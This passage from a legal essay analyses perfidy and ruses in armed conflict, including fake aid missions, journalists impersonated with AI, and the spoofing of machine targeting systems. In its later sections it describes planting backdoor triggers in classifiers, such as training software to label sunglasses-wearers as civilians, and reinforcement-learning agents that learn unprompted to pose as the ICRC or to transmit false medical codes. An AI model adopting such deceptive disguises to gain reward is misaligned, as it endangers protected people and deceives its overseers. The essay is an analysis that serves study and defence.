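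Self-defence and necessity are not much stronger defences. The hostages had suffered terribly, but there was no sign that the guerrillas were about to harm them when the team captured the guerrillas. These defences might also excuse the team's use of force but not its bad faith. Dehn takes reprisal more seriously. A reprisal is an otherwise unlawful act meant to make an enemy stop breaking the law. Hostage-taking is a war crime, and the rescue ended this instance of it. But a reprisal requires a warning, which would have ruined the plan, and the ICRC's study finds no right of reprisal in civil wars. The soldiers could probably have relied on superior orders, because the law on capture was so uncertain that their orders were not manifestly illegal.

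### The muted reaction

Hardly anyone objected to the fake aid mission itself. The UN Secretary-General welcomed the rescue. Human Rights Watch at first commended it for respecting IHL, and later criticised only the use of the emblem. The ICRC's public criticism also concerned only the emblem. MercoPress' *Red Cross emblem* (2008) reported this criticism as an accusation that Colombia had broken the Geneva Conventions by deliberately using the emblem.

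Jackson's preferred explanation for the reaction to the capture is that customary law does not ban such captures in civil wars. Dehn considers several others. People may have seen the capture as a trivial breach, or as "illegal but legitimate". He doubts that the reaction came from careful legal analysis. People were delighted to see the hostages free, and the FARC's long record of atrocities made its two captured members unsympathetic victims.

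The ICRC's silence on the capture is especially weak evidence of what the law permits. Its spokesman had told CNN that it was in a "confidential dialogue" with the Colombian authorities, so it may have said more in private. Another spokesman, Florian Westphal, told Swissinfo in July that it was extremely important for the ICRC to continue its work in Colombia. The ICRC needs the government's permission to reach victims, so it has reasons to be selective in its public criticism, and misuse of its own emblem is the obvious subject to raise.

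On 11 July, before the story of the bib broke, The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Colombian Military’s Rescue Operation May Be Harmful to Aid Workers* (2008) reported a warning from Michael Barnett, who taught courses on humanitarianism at the University of Minnesota. He expected the impersonation to make aid workers' lives harder, because fighters might now suspect them of belonging to the army. Ríos said in August that the ICRC had had no problems at its 12 offices in Colombia since the rescue. That is reassuring, but it covers only one month and only the organisation whose sign is easiest to recognise.

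The deception can do harm even without protest. After César's capture, a guerrilla commander who receives a call from an unfamiliar charity has good reason to suspect a trick. Dehn warns that accepting such captures would put aid organisations and other protected people at greater risk, and could make it unsafe for new aid organisations to operate.

### The same disguise with AI

The charity was one of the weakest parts of the Colombian disguise, and it would be one of the easiest to improve with AI. A language model could write a convincing website without spelling mistakes, invent years of field reports and answer emails from a suspicious commander. A synthetic voice could take calls to a working telephone number. The Colombians could also have cloned Cano's voice to confirm the order to hand over the hostages.

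None of this would change the legal analysis. Cano's cloned voice would be a ruse, the charity would raise the same questions about perfidy, and a red cross would still be unlawful. But a more convincing fake charity would make the red cross less useful. César's side had reason to look for familiar signs when strangers arrived in a white helicopter. If César had already exchanged messages with the charity for six months, the team might not have needed the red cross bib.

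That would remove the only part of the operation that the ICRC and Human Rights Watch publicly condemned. An adviser should therefore not clear an invented charity just because its logo is new. If the plan is only to free hostages, the adviser must choose between Dehn's and Onishi's views on simple perfidy. Guards usually have to travel with the hostages, and even on Dehn's more permissive view, the rescuers need a plan for dealing with those guards without killing them or, where AP I applies, capturing them.

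## Journalists and news outlets

Journalists are civilians under IHL but have no protective emblem of their own. Article 79 of AP I covers those on "dangerous professional missions in areas of armed conflict". Nobody may attack them except while they are taking a direct part in the fighting. Crawford and Davies (2014) point out in *The International Protection of Journalists in Times of Armed Conflict* that the article only confirmed a status reporters already had. Rule 34 of the ICRC's customary law study, edited by Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, also protects civilian journalists in civil wars.

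An attacker who poses as a reporter to get close to an enemy soldier and kill him is therefore feigning civilian status, one of Article 37's listed examples of perfidy. He does not need a forged press card, because IHL protects reporters whether or not they carry the identity cards that governments may issue. A plausible voice and the name of an outlet can be enough. The word "PRESS" on a vest is not a protected sign, and a soldier who wears the vest without harming anyone does not breach Article 38.

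Some people who work as reporters are not civilians. A soldier who writes for his army's own magazine is a combatant, so a forger who impersonates him does not invoke civilian protection. Correspondents accredited to travel with an army are civilians, although they receive prisoner-of-war treatment if the enemy captures them.

### The killing of Ahmad Shah Massoud

The best-known killing by false journalists took place long before deepfakes. Schloss recounts in *25 years since Ahmad Shah Massoud's assassination* that on 9 September 2001, two al-Qaeda members posing as television journalists sat down with Massoud, an Afghan commander who had spent years fighting the Taliban. They set off a bomb hidden in their camera equipment and killed him.

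AP I did not apply, because Afghanistan joined it only in 2009 and the war was a non-international conflict between the Taliban, with al-Qaeda fighters beside them, and the alliance Massoud led. The ICC's statute did not apply either, because it entered into force only in July 2002. The relevant law was therefore the customary ban on perfidy, which the *Tadić* decision had extended to internal conflicts in 1995. Massoud was a military commander, so his enemies could have shelled his headquarters without violating IHL, but the disguise made this attack unlawful.

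A defence lawyer might argue that Massoud admitted the men because he wanted publicity and thought they were harmless, and never considered whether the law protected them. Under AP I, Onishi's "legal fiction" would overcome this argument, because the treaty lists feigned civilian status as perfidy. Customary law has no equally authoritative list, though a tribunal would probably use the treaty's. The facts supporting a finding of perfidy are also about as strong as they could be, since the men's apparent civilian status got them and their bomb into the room and the killing followed at once.

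### An interview that ends in a strike

Suppose State A creates a synthetic reporter with a face, a voice and a list of published articles. State A uses it to interview one of State B's artillery officers by video and ask what he can see from his window. He describes a water tower, which State A uses to work out where he is. Two days later, State A shells the building and kills him.

This is probably not perfidy, because the officer relied on ordinary trust in the press. He believed that the reporter was a civilian, but he gave her no protection on that account, and he could not have shot at her anyway because she was only on a screen. One way to check this is to imagine a soldier from State B's army magazine, who has no protected status, in her place. If the officer would have described the water tower to the soldier too, civilian status played no part in the officer's death.

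State B's lawyer could reply that Article 37 lists feigning civilian status as an example of perfidy, that State A did this, and that a man died as State A intended. But the examples illustrate the definition, which still requires the deception to invite confidence in a legal protection. The legal fiction makes sense for a soldier who meets a disguised attacker and has to decide whether to treat him as a civilian. Applying it to a video call in which the victim had no such decision to make would stretch it much further.

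The two-day gap matters more under the American test than under AP I. The U.S. Army and Marine Corps handbook requires a "nexus in time" between the treacherous act and the killing, meaning an immediate tactical advantage. A strike two days later would probably fail that test. AP I contains no such phrase, so a state party would have to argue about whether the harm was foreseeable, and here it plainly was. If the reporter kept the officer talking while a missile was on its way, the timing would satisfy the American test, but the officer would still have relied only on ordinary trust.

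A different request would make the interview perfidious. Suppose the reporter says that her camera crew is about to cross the officer's sector in a white van and asks him to hold his fire. He does so because he believes the people in the van are civilians, but they are soldiers, and they kill his men.

### Cloned outlets and presenters

Forgers have already impersonated news organisations to spread false stories about the war in Ukraine. In February 2024, a deepfake used the cloned voice of a presenter on the French channel France 24 to report that President Emmanuel Macron had cancelled a visit to Ukraine because of a plot to kill him. A year later, a fabricated video with the logo of E! News, an American entertainment outlet, claimed that the US government's aid agency had paid film stars to visit Ukraine. Elon Musk shared the video, which researchers linked to a pro-Russian campaign known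 as Matryoshka or Operation Overload. The campaign counterfeits news brands and had begun using commercial AI tools to clone voices.

Those fakes were aimed mainly at the public, whose protection raises separate questions. A military version might show a well-known presenter reporting that a bridge has collapsed, to send an enemy battalion down another road into an ambush. This would be a ruse. The handbook lists bogus newspapers among permissible deceptions, and a bogus broadcast works the same way. IHL does not protect soldiers' trust in a famous broadcaster, even if they trust the broadcaster more than their own government.

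The broadcaster's logo is not a protective emblem either, though copying it may infringe a trademark. This is true even for a neutral country's public broadcaster, because Article 39(1) covers the country's flag and military insignia, not television logos.

The content of the bulletin can still make it perfidious. If the cloned presenter reports that State A's garrison has surrendered, and State A ambushes the soldiers who go to accept the surrender, the case is the same as that of the fake message from the chief of staff in the Azure scenario.

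After such an ambush, the false bulletin gives State B no right to attack the real station. Crawford and Davies cite the committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the international tribunal. The committee considered that media which merely spread propaganda in support of a war effort are not legitimate targets. The case for protecting a station that had nothing to do with the bulletin is even stronger.

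The station would be worse off if State A's army ran the deception from the station's studio. Under the U.S. Army handbook, a civilian facility can become a military objective if an army uses it as a communications station. An army that clones a news brand on its own servers therefore exposes fewer journalists to attack than one that uses a real newsroom.

### The journalist who asks for a meeting

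State-linked hackers often pose as journalists to start conversations with their targets. In 2024, Google's security company Mandiant described how APT42, a hacking group linked to the Iranian state, impersonated reporters and news outlets to gain targets' trust and steal their passwords. Google reported in January 2025 that the group was also using Google's Gemini AI model to help create phishing campaigns. Stealing a password is not prohibited perfidy, but a few weeks of friendly correspondence can also lure a target to a particular place at a particular time.

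The clearest case of perfidy would repeat the attack on Massoud, with AI used only to make the interview request more convincing. The synthetic reporter arranges an interview with a colonel, and gunmen arrive posing as her camera crew. His guards take them for civilians and let them in, and the gunmen shoot him.

It would also be perfidy if she persuaded him to come by telling him the hotel was a press centre that both armies had to spare, and State A then bombed it with him inside. He might be wrong about the law, since his presence could make part of the hotel a lawful target, but his mistake would not excuse State A.

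In the hardest case, State A sends the colonel a plain invitation to a café, and a drone kills him as he gets out of his car. No one posing as a journalist approaches him, and he may have come because he wanted to see his name in print. An invitation from an old school friend might have worked just as well, which suggests that he did not rely on any legal protection. That is the better view, but it is less secure than in the water tower case, because State A feigned a status that Article 37 lists and the death followed directly from the invitation. If the colonel left his bodyguards behind because he was meeting a civilian, State B's argument is even stronger. A planner bound by AP I should not assume that a tribunal would accept the lure as a ruse, even if State A captured the colonel instead of killing him.

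### What American manuals allow

The U.S. Army handbook lists feigning civilian status to facilitate spying or sabotage among the deceptions that the law of war does not prohibit, and gives "false use of journalist credentials" as an example. It does not call this a ruse, because the deception may invite confidence in a legal protection. It also warns that the enemy may use its domestic law to prosecute those who practise such deceptions.

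"Sabotage" should be read narrowly here, because the same handbook treats feigning civilian status to kill or wound as perfidy. A saboteur may therefore use a press card to reach an unattended radar and disable it, but not to plant a bomb in an occupied command post.

The Pentagon's Law of War Manual caused a dispute with the press when it appeared in 2015. According to *Pentagon revises war manual to emphasize protections for journalists*, by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the first version said journalists could sometimes be "unprivileged belligerents", a category that includes guerrillas and spies. It also compared newsgathering to intelligence work and advised reporters to operate with the permission of "relevant authorities". The Pentagon said it had meant spies posing as reporters, or journalists who gave up their role to fight.

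The International Press Institute's *Ambiguities in U.S. Law of War Manual pose potential threat* accepted that terrorists can pose as journalists, but criticized the manual for not making clear how a real reporter might lose civilian status, or which authorities and documents would count as appropriate. Frank Smyth of the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ) thought it unwise and unrealistic to look for an authority on a battlefield.

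The Pentagon revised the section in 2016. *DoD Announces Update to the DoD Law of War Manual* attributes the changes to input from the news media. The new text calls journalism a civilian activity and drops the comparison with spying. The CPJ's advocacy director, Courtney Radsch, welcomed the revision. But David Glazier, a law professor interviewed by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, thought it changed the tone more than the law. He objected that the manual still listed the false use of press credentials as a permissible deception, which "unnecessarily invites suspicion that journalists may actually be spies or saboteurs".

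### The danger to real reporters

Glazier worries that a lawful deception can do some of the same damage as perfidy. An officer who learns that a synthetic reporter gave away a colleague's position will be more suspicious of the next real reporter who asks where he is stationed. His suspicion would have some legal basis, since under the revised manual a journalist who passes on information to direct an artillery strike loses civilian protection. If soldiers start to see ordinary questions as reconnaissance, they may detain or shoot reporters at the front.

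Reporters already face serious danger. The Press Emblem Campaign, a Geneva-based group whose figures Crawford and Davies reproduce, counted 545 journalists killed from 2007 to 2011, or about two a week. The count does not show how many were killed because someone took them for spies. Many attacks have other motives, such as silencing a reporter or collecting a ransom, and a ban on using the press as cover would not stop them.

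Defenders of spies posing as reporters say that intelligence services have always used cover, and that any plausible cover relies on the reputation of some innocent profession. If spies could not pose as reporters, they might pose as engineers or traders and endanger real engineers and traders instead. States also seem to tolerate the practice, judging by their muted reaction to the fake television crew in Operation Jaque.

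This defence is weaker for AI impersonation than for human spies. A human agent with a press card can work on only a few targets at a time and risks prison or worse if the enemy catches him, so intelligence services have reason to use press cover sparingly. A synthetic reporter can approach every officer in a division while its operator stays at home. The tradition of espionage supports the view that a single interview is lawful, but that tradition developed when each use of press cover took up an agent's time and put him in danger.

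Governments can restrict the use of journalism as cover without changing IHL. In 1996 the US Congress adopted a policy against using accredited journalists from American news organisations as intelligence agents, though the president can waive it. The policy applies to recruiting real journalists, so it would not prevent an agency from inventing one.

### Proposals for a press emblem

States have considered giving journalists a sign comparable to the red cross. Crawford and Davies trace Article 79 to a French initiative at the United Nations in 1970, which led to draft conventions on journalists in dangerous areas. States eventually addressed the subject in AP I. During the negotiations they rejected a proposal that journalists seeking protection wear a distinctive armband, mainly because it would make them conspicuous to combatants and might endanger the civilians around them. Some also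 worried that another emblem would weaken the existing ones, particularly those of medical staff. The legal scholar Yoram Dinstein also opposes a special regime for journalists, but he finds this last argument unconvincing because the newer protection for civil defence workers has not harmed medics.

The Press Emblem Campaign revived the idea in a draft treaty. Its emblem would be the word "PRESS" in black capitals on an orange disk. Only journalists could wear it, and they would have to prove their identity to an officer who asked.

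Many reporters do not want the emblem. Mark Willacy, an Australian correspondent who covered the 2003 invasion of Iraq, told Crawford and Davies that identifying himself as a journalist there was like painting a target on his forehead. He also expected one side in some war to make a batch of the badges and use them to launch an attack, which would immediately destroy the emblem's credibility.

Someone would also have to decide who counts as a journalist. Most reporters dislike seeking accreditation from any government, and in a civil war, asking the government for a badge could make a reporter look partisan to the rebels. A resident who wore the emblem for safety while filming an air strike on her phone might be liable for misusing it. In 2009 the Institut de Droit International, an association of international lawyers, concluded that recommending special protection for journalists was unrealistic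 while most of them opposed both accreditation and an emblem.

An orange disk emblem for reporters would close one gap in the law on impersonation. Article 38 forbids the deliberate misuse of internationally recognised protective signs, so a force that put the disk on a synthetic reporter would arguably break the law even if nobody was harmed. But the draft makes the emblem optional, so a forger could leave it out, and an officer used to seeing reporters without it would have no reason to be suspicious.

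## When a machine is deceived or does the deceiving

An officer who holds his fire because he sees an ambulance makes a legal decision. Armies are handing part of that decision to software, which sorts the vehicles and people that sensors detect into possible targets and those to spare. An enemy who knows how the software sorts them can exploit the law's protections without making any person believe something false.

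Samuel White, Jonathan Kwik and Dora Velenczei imagine such an attack in the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026). At dusk, an AI surveillance system detects a convoy on a contested highway. The vehicles send recognised humanitarian transponder codes and move like vehicles evacuating casualties, and their digital signatures match entries in a registry of protected vehicles. The system labels the convoy medical and recommends against attacking it. A second system, which controls the weapons, accepts the label and withholds fire. Minutes later the convoy, made up of uncrewed carriers, releases loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target), which cause casualties among the defenders.

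If a sentry had read the same signals and told his men to hold fire, the deception would have been perfidy under Article 37. Here, nobody considered whether the law protected the convoy. Whether it was still perfidy depends on what "inviting the confidence of an adversary" means when the adversary has left the decision to a machine.

### Two readings of "confidence"

On the human reading, the attacker must deceive a person. On the functional reading, his signal need only lead the enemy's system to act as the law would require if the signal were genuine. The Tallinn Manual 2.0 experts also disagreed about deceived computers. According to Price, most thought a computer system's confidence counts, while a minority held that confidence "presupposes human involvement".

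An adviser can sometimes avoid the dispute by finding a person who relied on the machine. Velenczei (2025), in *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems*, points out that belief is easier to establish when someone operates the system remotely, because the operator is then deceived. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, sees a better case for perfidy when a false classification persuades an operator to cancel a strike. If the convoy appeared on an officer's screen labeled "medical" and he told the battery not to fire on it, the attack is perfidy on both readings.

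Often there will be no such officer. An army may require a person to approve every strike, but it has less reason to require approval for not striking. Software that filters out protected vehicles may never show them to anyone, in which case the officer in charge does not know the convoy exists and has no belief about it.

### The objections from the treaty's wording

Price makes the fullest case that the adversary deceived must be human. Article 37 concerns killing, injuring or capturing an adversary, but nobody can kill or injure a computer, and armies "seize" objects rather than capture them. The deception must also lead the adversary "to believe" something about legal protection, and computers process information without believing anything. The American law on military commissions, like the elements of the ICC crime, also refers to the confidence or belief of "one or more persons".

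The argument about killing is the weakest of these, because the convoy did harm people, and Price accepts that the person deceived need not be the person who dies. The argument about the word "believe" is stronger, because the opposing force's commanders never formed a belief about the convoy itself. A supporter of the functional reading can say that the adversary is the opposing force as a whole, and that a force which programs its weapons to spare ambulances is acting on a belief about the law. But the commanders held that belief before the convoy set out.

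The references to "persons" matter mainly in criminal trials. The ICC crime leaves out capture, which Article 37 covers, so its elements do not determine what the treaty forbids states to do. But ICC judges must construe the definitions of crimes strictly, so a prosecutor who cannot identify a deceived person would struggle to convict anyone of treacherous killing.

Price also objects on practical grounds to a rule that would treat deceiving a computer about civilian status as perfidy. Cyberspace is mostly civilian, and by one estimate he cites, about 98% of US government communications travel over civilian networks. Malicious software escapes detection by resembling the harmless, usually civilian, code around it, so the rule would put the legality of most military cyber capabilities in doubt. Price expects that states would not follow it.

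White, Kwik and Velenczei largely avoid this problem by defining "AI-to-AI perfidy" narrowly. The attacker must simulate a protected cue, design the deception to exploit the enemy's recognition system, induce that system to comply with the law, and use its compliance to harm people. Disguised code that gets past an antivirus program does not meet this definition, because the program fails to detect a threat rather than sparing something on legal grounds.

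### The compliance paradox

The case for the functional reading rests on the purpose of the ban on perfidy. White, Kwik and Velenczei argue that the ban exists to keep signals of legal protection reliable enough for armies to act on, not to protect feelings of trust. An army can act on those signals through a machine as well as through a sentry.

They describe a "compliance paradox". The more faithfully an army builds its systems to respect protected status, the more easily an enemy can exploit them by faking that status. If the law permits this, the army has a reason to build systems that give less weight to that status.

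In the convoy example, the defenders can respond to the attack by setting their weapons to ignore medical transponder codes, and those weapons may then fire on the next real medical convoy. Distrust could also spread faster than it does among soldiers. After a false surrender, each platoon decides for itself whether to trust the next white flag, but an army that runs the same model on all its systems can make them all disregard a protective signal overnight. Attackers can repeat a successful deception just as quickly by copying software across a whole fleet, without needing soldiers who are willing to fight under a false red cross.

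Price replies that the law should not protect an army's confidence in its own equipment. He would treat computer systems like codes and passwords, which armies must guard themselves. He does see a danger for autonomous weapons. Soldiers might wear stickers that a weapon's software classifies as a red cross but that people cannot recognize as one. Armies might then give up systems that distinguish civilians from combatants better than people do, or lower the standards programmed into those systems. He proposes extending the rules on emblems to cover such images and leaving the law of perfidy unchanged.

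The comparison with passwords does not suit the convoy, because an army that loses the password protecting it can issue another, but the wounded of both sides rely on the medical signal for protection and cannot replace it when somebody abuses it. Extending the emblem rules is sensible, but states would have to agree to it.

Those rules already cover part of the problem. AP I provides for distinctive electronic signals that identify medical transports, and Article 38 forbids their misuse. If the convoy's codes were among those signals, its operators broke the law on either reading of "confidence". Velenczei cites Bill Boothby, one of the main contributors to the Tallinn Manual, who gives the example of a weapon programmed to hold fire for a white flag. An attacker who waves a white flag to get past the weapon is misusing the flag, whether a person or a camera sees it.

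Kwik and Velenczei, who wrote the 2026 article with a third author, had both earlier leaned towards the human reading. Kwik preferred it in 2024, arguing that machines are "just executing their programming". In August 2025, Velenczei called the capacity of autonomous AI to be deceived under Article 37 "highly limited, if not impossible". Their joint article relies on the rule's purpose and offers no new evidence about its wording, so it is too confident in claiming that AI-to-AI perfidy fits "comfortably" within the existing ban. Its argument about the rule's purpose is still stronger than the one for the human reading. A state that has joined AP I should not plan an attack like the convoy's in the hope that a tribunal will require proof that a person was deceived.

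### The commander's insulin pump

In one of the CCDCOE's cases, State A discovers that one of State B's commanders is diabetic and uses an insulin pump that a healthcare provider can control remotely. State A's operatives take over the remote control with malware that authenticates itself as an approved medical provider, then kill the commander with an overdose. The case involves no recognised signal and no decision to hold fire.

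The CCDCOE accepts that State A exploited the protected status of a medical provider and that an adversary died. But no human judgment was involved on State B's side, so the CCDCOE leaves open whether the killing was perfidy. The answer depends on whether perfidy requires gaining the confidence of a human being or whether gaining that of a computer system is enough. The CCDCOE also finds no misuse of an emblem, so if a human being is required, State A may have broken none of the rules on deception.

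The functional reading in the 2026 article would cover the convoy but does not clearly cover the pump. The convoy's signals made a weapon hold fire, as the law requires for medical vehicles. The pump accepted a credential, as it would have in peacetime. It did not spare anyone, and nobody had programmed it to apply the law of war. Faking the credential is therefore closer to using a stolen password than to faking an ambulance. Price makes this point about a similar case, in which malware disguised as a manufacturer's update reaches an official's pacemaker. The pacemaker accepts the malware because it meets the conditions in the code, regardless of the malware's supposed civilian status.

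Still, the human equivalent would be perfidy, because an assassin who enters the commander's tent dressed as a civilian doctor and injects him with a fatal dose has feigned civilian status to kill him. It is uncomfortable to say that the same killing becomes lawful when the assassin deceives the commander's medical equipment instead of the commander.

Price tests his view with three versions of the pacemaker attack. In the first, the device accepts updates automatically. In the second, the owner has to approve the false update on his phone, and does. In the third, the owner could have chosen to approve each update himself, but the malware changes the setting so that his approval is no longer required. Price finds perfidy only in the second version. He admits that the distinction seems arbitrary but argues that the law punishes the deception of people, since the death of a combatant does not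 by itself make people trust each other less.

That answer is reasonable for the first version but works badly for the third, where the attacker escapes the rule by removing the victim's chance to be fooled. A planner who knew the human reading would have a reason to design every operation that way.

The pump case is therefore much harder to decide than the convoy case. A cautious adviser would still reject the plan, because most of the Tallinn experts thought a very similar attack on a pacemaker would break the rule.

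### Signals that only a machine can read

An attacker can sometimes deceive a machine without copying a transponder code or a red cross. Kwik recounts that in 2017, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology 3D-printed a turtle that any person would recognise as a turtle. Google's image classifier labelled it a rifle with around 90% certainty, even when the researchers turned it round.

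The trick works because a classifier learns statistical patterns from thousands of examples, and some of those patterns mean nothing to people. Someone who finds the right pattern can put it on a sticker or a uniform without access to the enemy's system. Someone with some access to the training data can also plant examples that teach the system to respond to a chosen trigger. Kwik imagines an army that teaches its enemy's software to classify anyone in sunglasses as a civilian, then gives its troops sunglasses.

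A soldier gets the same practical benefit whether the software fails to detect him or labels him "civilian", since it does not fire at him in either case. Kwik suggests that the law might treat the two cases differently. An undetected soldier resembles one in camouflage, but a soldier labeled "civilian" escapes attack because of a status that IHL protects, so his pattern might amount to perfidy.

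Attackers often cannot see which label the enemy's system produces. An army may try different patterns until the enemy's drones stop shooting, without knowing whether they now classify its soldiers as trees or as ICRC staff. Kwik thinks an intent to abuse IHL is easier to establish when the attacker seeks a particular protected label than when it would accept any harmless one. In the sunglasses case, the intent is plain because the army chose the label "civilian".

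White, Kwik and Velenczei also consider signals with no visible meaning. A convoy might broadcast apparently random noise that makes the enemy's classifier label it a medical convoy. Or software might spare a network because its traffic metadata resembles that of a humanitarian organisation, although the metadata is not a protected sign. They would treat both as perfidy if the attacker deliberately engineered the result and exploited it.

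The case for perfidy is somewhat weaker here than for the original convoy. If the defenders' engineers find out that noise caused the error, they can retrain the model to ignore it, and real medical codes stay as credible as before. But if they cannot find the cause, they know only that vehicles labelled "medical" attacked their troops, and they may stop trusting the label. Such errors are hard to trace, so the risk to real medical vehicles is serious.

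Software can also detect protected people who are not there. Kwik gives the example of a weapon that cancels a strike if it detects too many civilians near the target. The enemy manipulates it into detecting dozens of civilians on the roof of a military compound. Kwik's first instinct is that this is not human shielding, because no real civilian is in danger. It is not prohibited perfidy either if the only result is that the compound survives. But if the garrison planned to use the pause to fire on its attackers, the functional reading would make the garrison liable for the same kind of abuse as the convoy.

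The table shows the results under AP I for an international conflict in which State A's deception leads to the deaths of State B's soldiers, as State A planned.

| What State A does | Human reading | Functional reading |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes a "medical" label that persuades an officer to cancel a strike | Perfidy | Perfidy |
| Sends medical codes to a weapon system that nobody is supervising | Not perfidy | Perfidy |
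| Gives a commander an overdose through his insulin pump | Not perfidy | Doubtful |
| Designs a pattern that makes software label its soldiers "civilian" | Not perfidy | Probably perfidy |
| Designs a pattern that makes its soldiers invisible to software | Not perfidy | Not perfidy |

### Software that finds a protected disguise

When a commander tells a language model to pose as a nurse, the software is his tool and his intent is what counts. What the law requires is less clear when nobody told the software to pose as anyone.

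This could happen with the cyber-defence agent that Kwik and Wiese discuss for the Lieber Institute, a program that detects attacks on a military network and chooses how to respond. Its developers use reinforcement learning, in which the program tries actions and receives a reward for good results, such as fewer successful attacks. Past data may show that attackers hit systems linked to the ICRC less often than others, and many websites explain that the ICRC has legal protection. The agent also has tools for building decoys that resemble other systems. If its opponents obey the law, disguising the network as the ICRC's will reduce attacks and so earn a higher reward.

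Kwik and Wiese present this as a risk and do not report an actual case. Their argument is plausible because an agent would need no hostile motive or unusual ability. Agents of this kind can already use decoys to delay and confuse attackers in ways their designers did not program.

Many decoys are lawful. In another of the CCDCOE's cases, State A builds layers of fake military networks, and State B's hackers waste time breaking into them. This is a ruse, because real military networks have no protection under IHL.

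Article 38 requires neither intent nor a result, so a Red Cross disguise is unlawful even if the people who run the agent did not expect it. Kwik and Wiese also think it makes no difference whether the disguise fools a human analyst or the enemy's software, so the dispute over "confidence" does not arise. But the disguise is not prohibited perfidy, because nobody intended a betrayal and the disguise only protected the network from attack, without killing anyone.

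Kwik and Wiese think an agent may imitate an ordinary civilian network if the purpose is purely defensive. They compare this to camouflage, but the comparison is a little generous because building a website for an invented company is active deception. The disguise is not prohibited perfidy, but it could still be unlawful under Onishi's stricter view of simple perfidy.

If the agent imitates the enemy's own network, it raises the same disputes as the use of enemy uniforms and insignia. A defensive disguise is lawful if the ban applies only to attacks, but the wording of AP I also covers "shielding" military operations, which is what the agent is doing. State A could still argue that digital identifiers are not emblems.

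### Whose intent counts?

The defensive agent harms no one, so it does not test the requirement of intent. Suppose State A trains armed drones in a simulation and rewards them for reaching their targets. The simulated enemy obeys the law and holds its fire when the drones transmit medical codes, so they learn to transmit them. In their first real battle, the drones transmit the codes, get through and kill State B's soldiers.

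Software cannot be guilty of perfidy because, as Boothby (2025) notes in *AI Warfare and the Law*, machines have no criminal responsibility. He adds that international crimes require intent and knowledge, and that a commander who is unaware of a crime has neither. He asks whether the software designer might be the perpetrator but does not settle the question. He also lists "confidence" and "belief" among the words whose meaning is still a problem for lawyers who write about AI.

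Whether State A committed perfidy should depend on what the people involved knew. If engineers saw the false codes in the simulation's records and left the behaviour in because it worked, they chose to exploit State B's respect for medical vehicles, just as if they had programmed it themselves. If nobody had seen or foreseen the behaviour, nobody intended to betray anyone, and State A has not committed perfidy. State A has still misused a medical signal if the codes are among those AP I recognises.

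An army that suspected its drones might imitate protected vehicles and did not check falls between these cases. White, Kwik and Velenczei restrict their definition to deliberate conduct and leave open what should follow from recklessness. The text of Article 37 requires intent, so a failure to check is probably not enough for perfidy, though the army may have broken its separate duty to review new weapons. Once State A has learned what its drones did in the first battle, it can hardly claim that the imitation in the second was an accident.

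This gives armies an incentive to test their drones less thoroughly, because an army that knows less about its drones is harder to accuse of perfidy. The ban on improper use of emblems partly offsets this, because ignorance does not excuse a state that violates it. That is a good reason to read the ban as covering electronic signals as well as painted emblems.

### What designers can do

Designers can restrict which identities an agent may adopt. Kwik and Wiese suggest adding supervised learning, in which people train the agent not to imitate certain domains, signs and IP addresses, while leaving it free to look for other ways to confuse attackers. They warn that the combination is technically difficult because the agent faces a very large number of possible situations and actions.

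A fixed filter outside the learned model would be a simpler safeguard. It could block any decoy that displays a red cross or uses the words "Red Cross", whatever the agent has learned. But it would catch only the signs on its list, and an agent might learn that some unlisted piece of metadata deters attackers just as well.

Testing should include simulated opponents that respect the law, because a protected disguise earns a reward only if the other side spares protected systems. An agent trained only against opponents that attack everything may show no sign of using such disguises until it meets a law-abiding enemy.

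The ICRC's proposed digital emblem could help as well, because it relies on certificates that an agent would be very unlikely to fake.

Designers of targeting systems can make the convoy's trick less useful without ignoring medical signals. A system can spare a vehicle but keep tracking it, and raise the alarm as soon as the vehicle launches a drone. It can also show an officer every vehicle it has classified as protected. He may then notice a medical convoy where he expects none. If he doesn't, his side still has a stronger legal position, because the enemy who faked the label has deceived a person and cannot defend himself by saying that he only fooled a machine.

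## When the false message reaches civilians

Armed forces sometimes want to deceive civilians, because a frightened crowd can block a road and a demoralised public may press its government to give up. The ban on perfidy does little for these civilians because it protects only an adversary's confidence, as in the case of the hijacked Red Cross app. Article 37 does not cover a lie that kills a hundred civilians but harms no soldiers.

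In March 1974, Ghana proposed that AP I give civilians broader protection, against "propaganda in whatever form", but it withdrew the amendment four days later, according to Brown (2023) in *Digital Psychological Operations and the Law of Armed Conflict*. Brown quotes the legal scholar Yoram Dinstein, who considers it "incontrovertible" that armies may direct non-violent psychological warfare at civilians.

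Deceived civilians therefore depend on the other rules of IHL, which every ruse must respect. In *Foghorns of war*, ICRC legal advisers Rodenhäuser and D'Cunha (2023) explain when information operations become unlawful. IHL does not protect the truth, democratic processes or freedom of expression. An invented story about a general's health can therefore be lawful, and a party may even urge civilians to oppose their own government. But a party may not encourage violations of IHL, set out to terrorise civilians, obstruct humanitarian work or expose prisoners of war to public curiosity. Because of this last rule, publishing even a genuine video of a prisoner's interrogation can be unlawful.

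Hitoshi Nasu, a law professor at the US Military Academy, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Deepfake Technology in the Age of Information Warfare* that a deepfake will seldom be an attack, and is generally a lawful ruse unless it is perfidy or a means of terror. Law outside IHL adds little, because the ban on intervening in another state's affairs covers only coercion and few states have joined a 1936 convention against false broadcasts. The limits that the ICRC lawyers identify concern violence, dignity and aid. Their account is compatible with Nasu's, and neither includes a general ban on confusing the public.

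Four sets of rules in AP I matter most for a false message that reaches civilians.

| Rule | When it covers a message | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Constant care, Article 57(1) | The message is part of a military operation | Take care to spare civilians |
| Ban on terror, Article 51(2) | The message is an act or threat of violence meant primarily to terrorise civilians | Do not send it |
| Protection of relief, Articles 70 and 71 | The message obstructs relief work or endangers its staff | Let agreed relief through and do not harm the staff |
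| Rules on attacks, mainly Articles 51 and 57 | The message counts as an "attack" | Never target civilians, and avoid excessive harm to them |

### Can a message be an attack?

AP I defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", but the definition also covers violence against civilians. Lawyers disagree about whether the act itself must be violent or whether violent consequences are enough.

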